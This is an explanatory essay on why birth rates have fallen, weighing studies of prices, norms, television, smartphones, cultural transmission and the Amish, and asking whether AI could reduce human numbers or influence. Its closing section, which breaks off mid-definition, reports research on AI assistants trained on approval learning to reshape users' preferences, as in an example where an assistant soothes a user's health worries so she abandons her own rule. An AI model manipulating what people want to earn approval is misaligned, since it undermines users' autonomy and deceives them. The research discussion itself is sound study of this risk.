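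Kearney and Levine's explanation includes both prices and changed norms. They write that attractive alternatives raise the opportunity cost of children, or everything a parent has to give up, which Becker would count as a price. In their revised paper, they add norms and the circumstances of each generation to Becker's model, and describe the result as neither "a simple change in preferences" nor a direct response to prices.

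Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick are even less committed. They are left with preferences and norms "more by elimination than by conviction", and conjecture that modern life, with its large organisations and formal credentials, makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none. They also point out that children come in whole numbers. If 100 women have 180 children between them and 50 of the women instead have one child fewer, fertility drops from 1.8 to 1.3, which could happen without any of them changing her mind very much.

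### Do people have the families they want?

Most surveys do not show that people want fewer children. UNFPA, the UN's reproductive health agency, surveyed more than 108,000 people aged 18 to 39 in 73 countries for *Lives, Choices and Futures* (2026). Two was the most common ideal number of children in five of seven regional groups, and respondents in much of sub-Saharan Africa wanted more. Yet people aged 35 to 39 tended to have fewer children than their ideal, according to Down To Earth's *Hopeful about the future, uncertain about family*. The respondents were all internet users, and UNFPA warns that they do not represent their countries' populations.

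UNFPA concludes that economic and housing constraints, rather than a rejection of family life, are holding young people back. Many of its findings fit that conclusion. Some 88% of respondents said financial security was important before becoming a parent, and 87% said the same of a stable job. But around a quarter of those aged 25 to 39 who wanted a partner were single and not dating, and cheaper housing would only partly relieve that constraint.

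The gap is weaker evidence of constraint than it looks, though. People asked for their ideal number of children don't have to say what they would give up to have them. The couple in the table could truthfully name two as their ideal at every level of leisure and still stop at one, even if there were no barrier a government could remove. And when people call financial security important, that doesn't show how many of them would have had another child if they had been secure. The surveys are evidence against the idea that most people have stopped liking the thought of children. But a stable ideal of two is compatible with children becoming more expensive, and with a change in how people rank children against everything else.

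Some people have more children than they wanted. *Social and economic barriers, not choice, driving global fertility crisis* (Global Issues, 2025) reports that in an earlier UNFPA survey, one in three adults had experienced an unintended pregnancy and one in five had felt pressure to have children they did not want. When unwanted births become rarer, fertility falls even if prices and tastes stay the same. On a Chicago Booth podcast, the historian Niall Ferguson attributed about a third of the decline in American fertility since 2007 to fewer unintended births.

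### How good a precedent is this for AI?

The decline in births shows that people can greatly reduce their own numbers through separate private choices, under very different governments and at very different incomes, without anyone choosing the total. No obvious mechanism slowed the decline, either. On the same podcast, the economist Luigi Zingales observed that when producers make less of something, its price usually rises and others make more, but when a couple decides against having a child, that gives nobody else a reason to have one.

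Even people who understood the causes underestimated how far fertility would fall. Fernández-Villaverde wrote his 2001 dissertation on why having children was turning from a necessity into a choice, and he expected a large decline. He told Thompson that at the time he would have guessed a rate of about 1.7 or 1.8 children per woman for Colombia in 2026, but the actual rate is 1.1.

None of this is evidence that AI will have a similar effect. Most of the decline came before chatbots, and much of it followed from lower child mortality, better schooling and contraception. The role of television and phones is a separate question. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick say AI could change the outlook, but they don't say in which direction.

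Falling birth rates are also a much better precedent for population decline than for a loss of influence. Many women had fewer children because they had gained more control over their work, their money and whether they became pregnant, so their influence grew. Researchers studying a loss of influence would also have no records comparable to birth registers. Even with fertility data for 236 countries, they have not agreed on how much of the decline in births is due to prices and how much to tastes.

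## Have television and smartphones lowered birth rates?

Television and smartphones reached some places years before others, so researchers can compare births in places with and without them. The usual method, difference-in-differences, takes the change in births where the new medium arrived and subtracts the change over the same years where it did not. The result measures the medium's effect only if births in both sets of places would have moved in parallel without it. Nobody can observe whether they would have, and most disputes about these studies concern that assumption.

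A new medium could lower births by changing what people want. It could also lower them without shaping preferences, by teaching people something, such as how contraception works, or by taking up time that couples would have spent together.

### Soap operas in Brazil

Brazil's total fertility rate fell from 6.3 in 1960 to 2.9 in 1991, although the government never had a policy of reducing births. The military regime was more interested in populating remote areas, and for a time it was illegal to advertise contraceptives. The share of households with a television rose from 8% in 1970 to 81% in 1991, and most Brazilians of every class watched the eight o'clock soap opera on the Globo network. *Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2012) studied how this affected births. In the 115 Globo soaps it examined, 72% of the main female characters aged 50 or below had no children,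 and another 21% had only one.

Globo's signal reached different areas in different years, so researchers could make a difference-in-differences comparison. Conversable Economist's *Brazilian Soap Operas and Fertility Rates* (2012) quotes the main results from the published article. Globo's arrival lowered a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year by 0.5 percentage points, or 5% of the average. An extra 1.6 years of schooling had a similar effect. The spread of Globo accounts for only about 7% of the fall in births during the 1980s.

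An earlier draft by La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2008) checks whether Globo simply went first to places where families were already getting smaller. Births started falling only after the signal arrived, and neither a future signal nor one in a neighbouring area predicted lower births. Governments also tended to grant television licences to political allies, which makes it less likely that the network's expansion followed local birth rates. According to The Communication Initiative, Globo disputed the findings, replying that its soaps reflected the trends of the time and did not cause them. The soaps' writers probably did follow social trends, but that does not explain why births fell in each area only after the signal reached it.

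Women might also have had fewer children just because they spent their evenings in front of a screen. Four findings suggest that the content mattered too:

- **Names.** In areas with the signal, there was a 33% chance that the 20 most popular baby names included a main character from that year's soaps. Elsewhere the chance was 8.5%.
- **A rival network.** SBT, which showed imported programmes that Brazilians did not generally find realistic, had no significant effect on births when it arrived.
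- **Plots.** Births fell more in the years just after soaps about people rising in society.
- **Age.** The effect was stronger for women close in age to that year's main female characters.

The names show that parents paid attention to the characters and admired them, but parents give up nothing by naming a baby after one. The SBT result is also weaker than it looks, because many households may already have had Globo when SBT arrived and may have watched little more television as a result. The findings on plots and age are more persuasive. People watched television every year, so viewing time alone would not explain why the effect depended on the characters in the story.

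Those two findings fit Hanson's prestige bias, and they make Brazil the best evidence that a medium can change how many children people want. But information could explain part of the effect, which was larger in poorer and less educated households. La Ferrara and colleagues suggest that these households had fewer other ways to learn about small families. A woman who had never met a prosperous couple with one child might have wanted that life as soon as she knew it was possible.

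### Cable television in India and a reality show in America

Unlike the Brazilian census, the survey used in Jensen and Oster's *The Power of TV* (2009) recorded attitudes as well as births. It followed 180 Indian villages between 2001 and 2003, and cable television arrived in 21 of them during those years. Afterwards, women in those 21 villages found wife-beating acceptable in fewer situations, had a weaker preference for sons and had more say in household decisions. They were also less likely to be pregnant. Jensen and Oster argue that attitudes in these villages had not been changing faster than elsewhere before cable arrived.

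A weaker preference for sons is a change in taste, and NBER's *Cable Television Raises Women's Status in India* quotes Jensen and Oster's suggestion that viewers copy lives they find desirable, without anyone telling them to. But births could also have fallen because some women had wanted fewer children all along and now had enough say at home to act on it. Cable would then have lowered births by giving women more influence, the opposite of disempowerment. It is also unclear whether these women will end up with smaller families. In the 2007 version of their work, Jensen and Oster report that births fell mainly because women waited longer between them, and three years is too short to show how many children they had in the end.

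In both countries, viewers seem to have copied what they saw. The MTV programme *16 and Pregnant*, which followed American teenagers through pregnancy and the difficult first months with a baby, may have discouraged viewers from doing the same. In *Media Influences on Social Outcomes* (2015), Melissa Kearney and Phillip Levine examined whether it reduced teenage births by comparing areas with larger and smaller audiences. The programme might have been most popular where many teenagers were already getting pregnant, so they used MTV's ratings from before it began to predict its audience in each area.

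The 2014 version of their study estimated that the show reduced teenage births by 5.7% over 18 months, about a third of the total fall in that period. The published version lowered the estimate to 4.3%. Google searches and tweets about birth control also rose on days when a new episode came out. This suggests that the show changed what viewers knew more than what they wanted. A viewer who learns how to avoid a pregnancy at 16, or how exhausting a newborn is, may want just as many children later.

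David Jaeger, Theodore Joyce and Robert Kaestner re-examined the result in *A Cautionary Tale of Evaluating Identifying Assumptions*. The effect disappeared once they allowed birth trends to differ between areas according to their ethnic make-up or unemployment rate before the programme began. The same method produced an apparent effect on births long before the first broadcast. MTV's audience was probably larger in places where teenage births were going to fall faster anyway. The searches are still evidence that viewers wanted to know about contraception, but the link to births is very doubtful.

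### The iPhone's first carrier

American births began a long decline after 2007, the year the iPhone went on sale. Until February 2011, the iPhone worked in the United States only with a contract from AT&T, whose mobile network reached some counties and not others. In *Is the iPhone Birth Control?*, Myers and Hooper (2026) looked for a connection between the iPhone and births by comparing 914 counties where the network reached more than 90% of residents with 1,399 where it reached fewer than 10%.

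Births to teenagers fell by 26.0% between 2007 and 2011 in the counties with good coverage, and by 13.8% in those with little or none. The iPhone cannot have caused all of this difference of 12.2 percentage points, because the counties also differed in other ways. The average county with good coverage was about 66% urban and had a median household income of $74,000, compared with 28% and $56,300 in the average county without it. Myers and Hooper used two methods to make the comparison fairer.

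Their first method, an entropy-balanced Poisson model, gives some of the counties without coverage more weight than others. It chooses the weights so that the two groups have the same average shares of Black, Hispanic and urban residents and of Republican voters. It then models births as

births = women × exp(county effect + year effect + *β* × coverage + controls),

where coverage is 1 in counties with the network and 0 in those without it, and *β* measures how far the two groups have moved apart since 2007. For ages 15–19, the average *β* over 2008–2011 was −0.046. Since exp(−0.046) is about 0.955, births were 4.5% lower than they would have been without coverage. For ages 20–24 they were 3.2% lower.

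The other method, synthetic difference-in-differences, matches counties by their past birth rates instead. It weights the counties without coverage so that their combined birth rate ran parallel to that of the counties with coverage before 2008, and it gives more weight to the most informative earlier years. The estimated reductions were 8.0% at ages 15–19 and 6.6% at ages 20–24.

The estimates differ so much partly because births to young women in the counties with coverage had started falling in 2006, a year before the iPhone came out. The Poisson model measures the effect from 2007, after that fall. The synthetic method includes the fall in its estimate of what would have happened anyway. Myers and Hooper prefer the synthetic estimates but report both.

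They then scaled the estimates to the whole country. The general fertility rate, the number of births per 1,000 women aged 15–44, fell by 6.2 between 2007 and 2011. They attribute 2.1 to 3.2 of that drop, or 33–52%, to the iPhone.

### Tests with a fake iPhone

A placebo test applies the same method to a case where there should be no effect. Myers and Hooper first pretended that the iPhone had arrived in 2003, 2004, 2005 or 2006. The synthetic method showed little effect at the youngest ages, as it should. The Poisson model did badly, because in five of the six age groups its largest fake effect was bigger than its actual estimate for 2008.

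They also tested other carriers. Verizon and Sprint had neither the iPhone nor Android phones until late 2009, so counties with only their networks should have shown no effect on births in 2008 and 2009. Neither carrier's test showed an effect at ages 15–19. At ages 20–24, the Verizon test showed no effect, but the Sprint test showed a significant fall of about 3%. The paper's main text describes both results for ages 20–24 as null, but its appendix reports the Sprint result as significant.

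Verizon's network also appeared to lower births at ages 25–39 by roughly 3–5% before it carried any smartphones of this kind. These false effects are about as large as, or larger than, the iPhone's estimated effects at those ages. Myers and Hooper therefore base their central claims on women under 25.

That makes the 33–52% figure hard to defend, because it includes older women. For women under 30, Myers and Hooper attribute only 20–35% of the fall in births to the iPhone. The overall figure is higher because they also estimate that births to women over 30 would have risen more without the iPhone, and the Verizon test is a good reason to distrust that estimate.

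The tests for 2011 are more favourable to the idea that smartphones lowered birth rates. By then Sprint had sold Android phones long enough to affect a full year of births, and births at ages 15–24 were about 8% lower in counties with only Sprint's network. Verizon's result was smaller and not statistically significant at ages 15–19, and close to zero at ages 20–24.

### Could it have been the recession?

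The demographer Jennifer Dowd thinks the study attributes to the iPhone an effect that had another cause. In *Did the iPhone Cause the Baby Bust?*, Dowd (2026) points out that AT&T built its network in populous, well-off places, and that the housing crash of 2008 hit cities especially hard. If the recession reduced births more in the places with coverage, the difference could look like an effect of the iPhone under both methods. The tests with fake dates cannot rule this out because they use only years before the recession.

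Myers and Hooper controlled for local unemployment, poverty, income and house prices, and the estimates for women under 25 remained negative and significant. Dowd replies in effect that these controls may not be enough, since two counties with the same rise in unemployment could respond to it differently. The weighted comparison counties, with a median income of $57,900, also remained much poorer than the counties with coverage.

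Dowd also objects to how few counties the Poisson comparison really uses. Few places without AT&T coverage resembled the more urban places with it, so the method put most of the weight on a small number of them. Statisticians measure this with an effective sample size,

effective size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights).

Ten counties with equal weights have an effective size of ten, but if one carries half the total weight and the other nine share the rest equally, the effective size is only 3.6. The 1,399 counties without coverage had an effective size of 77, so anything unusual about the few with the most weight could change the result. The synthetic method chooses its weights differently, but it had only five years of fairly flat birth rates to match. Dowd thinks almost any county could look like a good match over such a period.

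The number of iPhone owners is also a problem. In May 2011, about 12% of American women and 13% of men aged 20–24 had one. Myers and Hooper raise these figures to 14.0% and 15.2% for counties with coverage and ask how large the effect on owners would need to be. If couples formed at random, the chance that at least one partner owned an iPhone would be

1 − (1 − 0.140) × (1 − 0.152) = 0.27.

Their synthetic estimate for 2011 is a 10.1% fall in births at ages 20–24. If only these couples were affected, births to them would have to fall by about 37% (0.101 ÷ 0.27). The Poisson estimate implies 14%, and the range for teenagers is 40–56%.

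Myers and Hooper consider these numbers plausible and point out that the effect could extend beyond owners, because if a few people with iPhones stop organising parties, their friends without one also meet fewer people. Dowd finds it hard to believe that the early iPhone had such an effect. It had no app store until July 2008, Instagram did not launch until October 2010, and the first model cost $499 plus at least $59.99 a month. Yet the synthetic estimates show a sizeable fall in teenage births as early as 2008, and most babies born that year were conceived in 2007.

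Dowd suggests applying the same methods to foreclosures, unemployment or drug overdoses, which would be a good way to settle much of this. If AT&T coverage also appeared to change those, the recession or some other difference between the counties would be the more likely explanation for the change in births. Until someone runs such a test, the study supports a possible effect on women under 25, but not the claim that one phone explains a third to a half of the national decline.

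It is even less clear what the iPhone would have changed. Myers and Hooper suggest that it led people to spend less time with friends and view more pornography, and that it made information about contraception and abortion easier to get. National surveys show all three trends over the longer run, but none can link them to AT&T coverage. When Myers and Hooper tried to do so with time diaries, they estimated that full coverage reduced teenagers' time with friends by 20.5%, but the error range also includes a substantial increase.

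None of the mechanisms proposed in the iPhone study requires anyone to want fewer children. They mostly affect whether two people meet, have sex and conceive by accident, so the study is poor evidence for preference shaping even if its estimates are right.

### When everyone else is on the phone

A teenager who would rather spend the evening in the park may still stay at home if all their friends are online. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo (2026), in *The Collapse of Teen Fertility in the Digital Era*, build a model around this problem. Each teenager chooses between meeting in person and using a phone, and both are more enjoyable when others do the same. If *m* is the share of teenagers on phones, the benefits are

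in person: *α*(1 − *m*) + *θ*

on the phone: *β* + *δm* − *p*.

Here *α* and *δ* measure how much company matters in each place, *β* is what a phone is worth without any friends on it (unrelated to the *β* in the iPhone study), and *p* is its price after allowing for quality. Each teenager has their own *θ*, a fixed taste for meeting in person. They choose the phone if

*θ* ≤ *β* − *p* − *α* + (*α* + *δ*)*m*.

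As more teenagers switch, *m* rises, which raises the right-hand side and makes the phone the better choice for others too. If company matters enough compared with the differences in taste, a small fall in price can cause a sudden switch.

Hudson and Moscoso Boedo illustrate the model with *α* = 1, *β* = 1.5 and *δ* = 2. With those values, and tastes spread around zero as in their illustration, the share of teenagers who settle on phones depends on where they start:

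| Price of a phone | If nearly everyone starts in person | If nearly everyone starts on phones |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | under 1% | under 1% |
| 2.0 | 1% | 99% |
| 1.5 | 6% | over 99% |
| 1.4 | over 99% | over 99% |

In the middle column, hardly anyone changes their habits when the price falls from 2.0 to 1.5, but almost everyone does when it falls slightly further, although nobody's taste for company has changed. In the model, conceptions happen only when teenagers meet in person, so they fall proportionally as *m* rises.

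Hudson and Moscoso Boedo date the switch to 2006–2007, when the share of American teenagers with a mobile phone passed 50%. They argue that ordinary phones began the change and the iPhone sped it up. This does not fit easily with Myers and Hooper's study, which relies on comparing counties with and without access to one particular phone.

The best evidence for an effect of smartphones comes from comparing countries. In 19 rich countries, the teenage birth rate fell by about 2.2% a year before smartphones and 6.9% a year afterwards. The fall also sped up in Australia, which avoided the recession, and this is evidence against the recession as the main cause among teenagers. In England, where contraception was already free, under-18 conceptions fell by 69% between 2007 and 2020, so American health policy cannot be the whole explanation either.

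Births to women over 25 show no comparable break, so Hudson and Moscoso Boedo infer that smartphones mainly affected teenagers. But they first subtract the change in each country's overall birth rate, which would remove any effect phones had on women of all ages. Their graph shows that birth rates changed more among teenagers than among older women, but it cannot rule out that phones affected both groups.

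One study uses the ruggedness of the land to test for a causal effect within the United States. Cables and phone masts cost more to install in mountainous counties, so these counties tend to have worse connections for reasons that may have nothing to do with teenagers. Teenage births fell by about 10 percentage points more between 2003 and 2018 for every additional 10 percentage points of 4G coverage.

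Mountains affect more than phone signals, which weakens this evidence. Rugged counties are also poorer, and when Hudson and Moscoso Boedo control for income, the estimated effect of 4G shrinks by about 65%. They leave income out of their main model because better connections may raise it, in which case controlling for it would be a mistake. This is reasonable, but some of the poverty in mountainous counties is much older than the internet, so poor connections can't have caused it.

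Following each county over time gives a far smaller effect. The growth of fast broadband over the whole period would account for a fall of only about 4.6%, compared with a national fall of around 70%. The corresponding effect of 4G disappears when the analysis allows urban and rural counties to have different birth trends. The researchers argue that this adjustment removes most of the variation they need, because 4G reached cities first. They may be right, but the county evidence is still much weaker than the comparison between countries.

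The model is about how people use their time, and American time diaries support part of it. Between 2003 and 2019, the time 15- to 19-year-olds spent socialising in person fell from 68 to 38 minutes a day, while their leisure time on computers and phones rose from 22 to 96 minutes. Participation in sports teams hardly changed, so teenagers mainly gave up the unsupervised time in which accidental pregnancies are more likely.

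Surveys conflict on whether teenagers also had less sex. In the school survey that Hudson and Moscoso Boedo use, the share of students who had ever had sex fell from 47.8% to 38.4%. Myers and Hooper prefer a national household survey, in which the share of women aged 15–19 who had had sex in the past month stayed at about 25% while contraceptive use rose from 84% to 94%. If the household survey is right, better contraception explains more of the fall in births than less time together does. However, Hudson and Moscoso Boedo find that there were also more teenage suicides in the places where phones reduced births, which isolation might explain but contraception would not.

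Many of the missing births would have been unplanned, so the decline need not mean that teenagers wanted fewer children or would eventually have fewer. The model's implications for consent are more troubling, because a group can get stuck online even when most of its members would be happier if everyone met in person. Each member chooses freely, given where their friends are. Raising the price of a phone from 1.4 back to 2.0 would not undo the change, as the right-hand column of the table shows. If only one teenager gave up their phone, they would have hardly anyone to meet.

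## How can a taste for small families spread, and will it reverse?

Suppose that ten couples in a hundred have one child each and the other ninety have three each. The ten couples have 10 children between them and the ninety have 270. If children always copied their parents, the share who stop at one child would drop from 10% to 3.6% in one generation and keep falling. But if one in fifteen of the children from larger families (18 of the 270) picks up the custom from somebody else, its share stays at 10%. If more do, it spreads.

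Researchers call learning from parents vertical transmission, and learning from peers, media or machines horizontal transmission. A custom that leaves its followers with fewer descendants needs horizontal transmission to survive.

Children from small families get more money and attention, but the evidence suggests that this doesn't lead them to have enough children themselves to make up for their parents having fewer. Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, found that the descendants of small families were better off but that there were fewer of them.

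Colleran (2016), in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, divides the problem into three phases: how low fertility originates, how it spreads, and how it lasts. The three phases may have different causes.

### Ambition, prestige and conformity

Copying cannot explain the first small families, because there was nobody to copy. One explanation, which Colleran takes from Richerson and Boyd, starts with competition for status. Most people can become parents, but a firm has only one chief executive, and candidates who put off having children have a better chance of getting the job. People who win such positions are then more visible than the parents of large families. For example, a teacher with one child meets hundreds of pupils and may pass on an enthusiasm for long schooling without mentioning family size. Pupils who copy that ambition then have smaller families as a result.

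Prestige bias would then lead people who aren't seeking such jobs to copy the habits of successful people. Most models of this process assume that high-status people have fewer children, and Colleran thinks researchers should do more to explain why. Alvergne and Stevens (2021), in *Cultural change beyond adoption dynamics*, report that no study has yet shown that prestige bias causes lower fertility to spread. The evidence from Brazilian soap operas probably comes closest to showing this.

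Conformity, the tendency to follow the majority, can slow the spread of small families while they are rare and speed it up once they are the majority. In a village where 5% of couples stop at one child, a newcomer who copies one neighbour at random has a 5% chance of doing the same. A newcomer who looks at three neighbours and goes with the majority has only a 0.7% chance. Once 80% of couples stop at one, copying a single neighbour gives an 80% chance, and following the majority of three gives 90%.

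In one model that Colleran describes, a preference for small families can spread even against strong natural selection if people learn a lot from their peers and conformity is weak. In another model, which allows for contact between groups, a group with little schooling can pick up the preference from better-educated neighbours much earlier than it would alone.

The early stage of such a change is hard to observe, but Alvergne, Gibson and colleagues (2011) did so in four villages for *Social Transmission and the Spread of Modern Contraception in Rural Ethiopia*. They asked 943 women when they had first used modern contraception, and had the women and their husbands name their closest friends. Having friends who already used contraception did little to predict when a woman would start. Her education, religion and number of children were better predictors. Fewer than one woman in five had used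 contraception, so conformity may still have been holding it back, or copying may matter less at this stage than it does in the models. Women in high-fertility countries also often use contraception to space births, so using it doesn't necessarily mean they want a small family.

### Fewer conversations with relatives

Modern life also changes whom people talk to. Newson, Postmes and colleagues (2006), in *Influences on Communication about Reproduction*, suggest that relatives encourage people to have children slightly more than friends do, because relatives have a genetic interest in the result. Where most conversation is within the family, this encouragement keeps large families normal. When people move away for work or school, they talk more to colleagues and strangers, and the norms gradually change. One of their examples is the belief that every child needs a separate bedroom, which stops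 a couple in a three-bedroom house from having a third child. A would-be grandmother has more reason to argue with that belief than a colleague does.

Newson and colleagues tested the idea on 379 women. Each read a story in which a childless woman, Nicola, asks an older woman whether she should have a baby. Some participants answered as Nicola's mother and others as her friend, and then they gave their own opinion. When Nicola's husband was dying, the "mothers" had only about a quarter of the "friends'" odds of favouring pregnancy. When her circumstances were good, the "mothers" had about twice the odds, but this difference was not statistically significant.

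The theory depends on mothers pressing their daughters for grandchildren, but the experiment gives better evidence that mothers warn their daughters against having a baby at a bad time. Newson and colleagues' mathematical model shows that even a weak bias towards such pressing could add up over several generations, but only if the bias exists. Field studies give little support for it. Alvergne and Stevens report that women in Tanzania were more likely to use contraception if they had relatives on their mother's side, and that the presence of relatives made no difference in Gambia.

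If Newson and colleagues are right, AI companions would continue the trend toward smaller families, because a chatbot has no genetic interest in whether its users have children. Its makers could train it to encourage people to have children, though.

### Twenty-two Polish communities

The best evidence that neighbours affect family size comes from a farming area in Poland. *Community-level education accelerates the cultural evolution of fertility decline* (Colleran, Jasienska and colleagues, 2014) surveyed 1,995 women in 21 villages and one town. The communities were close together, similar in religion and ethnicity, and at about the same stage of economic development. Yet the average number of children among women past childbearing age ranged from 3.03 to 4.75 across communities.

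More educated women had fewer children, as they do in most places. An increase of one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation) in a woman's education was associated with 13% fewer children. An increase of one standard deviation in her community's average education was associated with 18% fewer, regardless of her own education. After allowing for other differences, the researchers' model predicted 3.25 children per woman in the least educated community and 1.64 in the most educated.

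The differences in family size between more and less educated communities came from the less educated women. If better careers and schools were the cause, we would expect educated women to respond most, since they could best use those opportunities. Less educated women who lived among educated neighbours also had more educated friends, which suggests that they were picking up their friends' ideas about family size. However, women in the educated communities named as many relatives among the people close to them as women elsewhere did, so Newson and colleagues' theory does not explain the result.

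The study cannot show that the neighbours caused the difference. Women who already wanted few children may have chosen educated friends or moved to places where small families were common. The explanation could also be economic. If the neighbours pay for years of their children's schooling, a mother who left school early may feel she has to do the same, and Becker's model would then predict that she has fewer children because each one costs more. Still, a woman's own education and income are not enough to predict how many children she will have.

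### Will large families win in the end?

Some researchers expect low fertility to correct itself. People who want many children tend to have them, and if their children inherit the wish, each generation will contain more people who want large families. Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, put this into a forecast. They started from the United Nations' 2017 projections but replaced the assumption that fertility settles around a long-run average with a formula from genetics:

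change in *f* per generation = *h*² × (*θ* − *f*).

Here *f* is the average number of children per woman, *h*² is heritability, the share of the variation in fertility that comes from genetic differences, and *θ* is the number of children in the average child's family. *θ* is larger than *f* because large families contain more of the children. For example, if one family has one child and another has three, the average is two children per family, but three of the four children belong to the larger family, so *θ* is 2.5.

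Collins and Page assume that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, a standard pattern for counts, which makes *θ* equal to *f* + 1. They set *h*² at 0.3, in the middle of the range from studies of twins and families. The formula then adds 0.3 children per woman in every generation, however low fertility is. They project a world fertility rate of 2.21 by the end of the century, compared with 1.82 without inheritance, and a population of 12.4 billion instead of 11.3 billion.

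Fertility has not followed this pattern so far. Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, point out that under this model, fertility in rich countries should have been rising for decades. World fertility is also already close to the level Collins and Page forecast for 2100.

Heritability can change too. Collins and Page cite research on Danish twins in which it was close to zero before fertility fell and as high as 0.4 to 0.5 while fertility was falling. Genes that lead people to have more children when contraception is available may have very little effect in a world with AI companions. *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* found that in France, the link between a woman's family size and her parents' weakened by about half between women born in the late 1920s and those born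 in the 1960s, although most studies of other rich countries found that the link stayed stable or grew stronger.

Collins and Page acknowledge that their forecast assumes no new way of life will lower fertility further, and they mention AI and very attractive virtual reality as developments that could upset it. They respond that a growing part of the population has kept having children despite careers and reliable contraception, so anything new would have to work differently from these to lower fertility further. AI companions might, because they could compete with a potential partner as well as with a child.

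*Correlations in fertility across generations* (Kolk, Cownden and Enquist, 2014) covers cultural as well as genetic inheritance, and its main issue is how often new ways of life appear. The Royal Society's *A fertile future?* (2014) describes the study's two models. In the simpler one, children inherit a preference for a large or a small family but can act on it only if one of their role models lives that way. At the start, most people would like a small family but have never seen one. Once some couples set an example, fertility falls quickly. It then recovers over the 25 simulated generations, because people who prefer large families have more children who share that preference.

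In the other model, lifestyles are more varied and children do not always share their parents' preferences. Fertility again falls and then rises, but it does not return to its original level. Kolk and colleagues conclude that low fertility will last only if new lifestyles that discourage childbearing keep appearing. AI systems that invent and test new entertainments within days might meet that condition without anyone intending it.

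### How many children have to stay

A religious community with large families grows only if enough of the children remain in it. Retention is the share of children raised in a group who keep its way of life as adults. If couples have *f* children on average and a share *r* of them stay, then, ignoring child deaths and converts, the group multiplies in each generation by

(*f* ÷ 2) × *r*.

| Children per couple | Share who stay | Group multiplies by |
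|---|---|---|
| 5 | 85% | 2.13 |
| 5 | 60% | 1.50 |
| 5 | 40% | 1.00 |
| 5 | 35% | 0.88 |
| 3 | 65% | 0.98 |

If couples have five children each, the group grows by half each generation when 60% of the children stay, breaks even at 40%, and shrinks by an eighth at 35%. The last row is more worrying for such a group, because the group shrinks even though neither figure looks disastrous. Three children is a large family in most rich countries, and nearly two-thirds of them stay.

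Arenberg and colleagues derive the same condition using daughters per woman, and show that a population can shrink even when outsiders are joining the high-fertility group. In their example, women in that group have 1.2 daughters each, and 80% of their children stay. Other women have 0.33 daughters each, and a quarter of their children join the high-fertility group. The population eventually shrinks by about 1% per generation. People with many siblings would still tend to have more children, which is the pattern that supporters of the rebound often cite.

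Arenberg and colleagues also doubt that high-fertility groups will keep having so many children. In 46 of the 48 mostly poorer countries they studied, younger generations of women had fewer children by age 30. In India, the same was true of all 16 groups they compared by region, religion, education and type of area. In the United States, religious women still have more children than other women, but fertility fell by about 20% in both groups between women born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s. The share of Americans who call themselves religious also fell, from 57% in 1988 to 43% in 2019.

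The Amish are the strongest case on the other side. The *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026), from the Young Center at Elizabethtown College in Pennsylvania, estimates that 421,200 Amish live in North America. Couples have five or more children on average, and at least 85% of the children join the church. In a WYSU (2024) report, the centre's director, Steven Nolt, gave higher figures of six to seven children and nearly 90%. The population therefore multiplies by between 2.1 and 2.9 each generation. This calculation leaves out converts, but they would make almost no difference, since research described in Amish America's *Only 154 People Have Joined the Amish in Nearly a Century* found only 154 over that period.

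To shrink the Amish population, AI would have to reduce retention from 85% to below 40%, reduce the number of children per couple from five to about 2.3, or make smaller changes to both. Amish fertility has already fallen somewhat. *How Long Until We're All Amish?* (2018) cites records from Geauga, Ohio, in which women born in the first half of the twentieth century averaged more than seven children and later generations had fewer. The Young Center says the population doubles about every 20 years, but its latest annual estimate shows growth of 2.5%, which would mean doubling in 28 years. One year's estimate is too rough to establish a slowdown.

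### Could the Amish keep AI out?

According to the Young Center's *Population Growth*, the Amish reject higher education, car ownership and the internet, and they grew from 200 congregations in 1951 to 3,115 in 2025. Television and smartphones spread through the rest of American society in those years. Their growth fits another model Colleran reviews, in which new norms cannot lower fertility where people learn little from outside their families. If the Amish most attracted to the outside world also leave in each generation, and that attraction runs in families, those who remain may become less attracted to it.

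The isolation is not complete, because many Amish work outside farming and members still influence one another. *Neighbors’ social attitudes predict variations in live births among the Amish* (Shetler and Anderson, 2025) found that the number of births in Holmes County, Ohio, varied with the attitudes of neighbors. So a new idea that reached a few households could spread to others without everyone needing a phone. The Haredim, who mostly live in or near cities, have to rely more on rules about technology than on distance.

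AI could also lower retention without changing what young people believe or want. A teenager who leaves the Amish has to find work, housing and friends in a society that expects more schooling than they have had. An AI tutor on a hidden phone could make leaving much easier for those who already want to go. But if AI takes the jobs that leavers usually find, staying on the farm may look better.

The Amish are also vulnerable because they rely on farmland. The Young Center lists affordable, fertile land among the reasons Amish families start new settlements. If companies bought up that land for data centres or automated farms, young couples might have fewer children or leave because they could not afford to live as their parents did. Refusing to use AI would not protect them from higher land prices.

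Even at the Young Center's doubling time of 20 years, the Amish would need more than two centuries to reach a billion people. They would have to maintain their large families and high retention throughout, while AI kept changing the society around them. Such a rebound could restore human numbers without restoring human influence, since people who had avoided computers for two hundred years would probably have little say in an economy run by machines.

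## Why would an AI trained to satisfy people change what they want?

Few people will keep AI out of their lives, and companies train AI systems partly on whether users like the results. If training rewards only their approval, changing what users want may be an easier way to earn it than giving them what they already want.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Suppose its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and during training, soothing her worries about her health led to more satisfaction than constantly urging her to eat well. So the assistant soothes her, she goes back to fast food without feeling guilty, and she is sincerely pleased with the service. Nobody at the company wanted this.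 The assistant can learn to do it without any wish to manipulate her, because training by trial and error strengthens whatever behaviour tends to be followed by a high score.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Researchers usually model an AI's decisions as a Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the AI takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and a reward function scores the result. The AI tries to maximize the total score. The reward function represents what the person wants, and it never changes.

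Carroll and colleagues drop the assumption that it never changes. Their Dynamic Reward MDP (DR-MDP) has five parts,

M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩:

- S is the set of states the world can be in.
- Θ is the set of states of mind the person can be in, each written θ.
- A is the set of actions open to the AI.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action a moves the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′.
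- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score that a person in state of mind θ gives to what happened.

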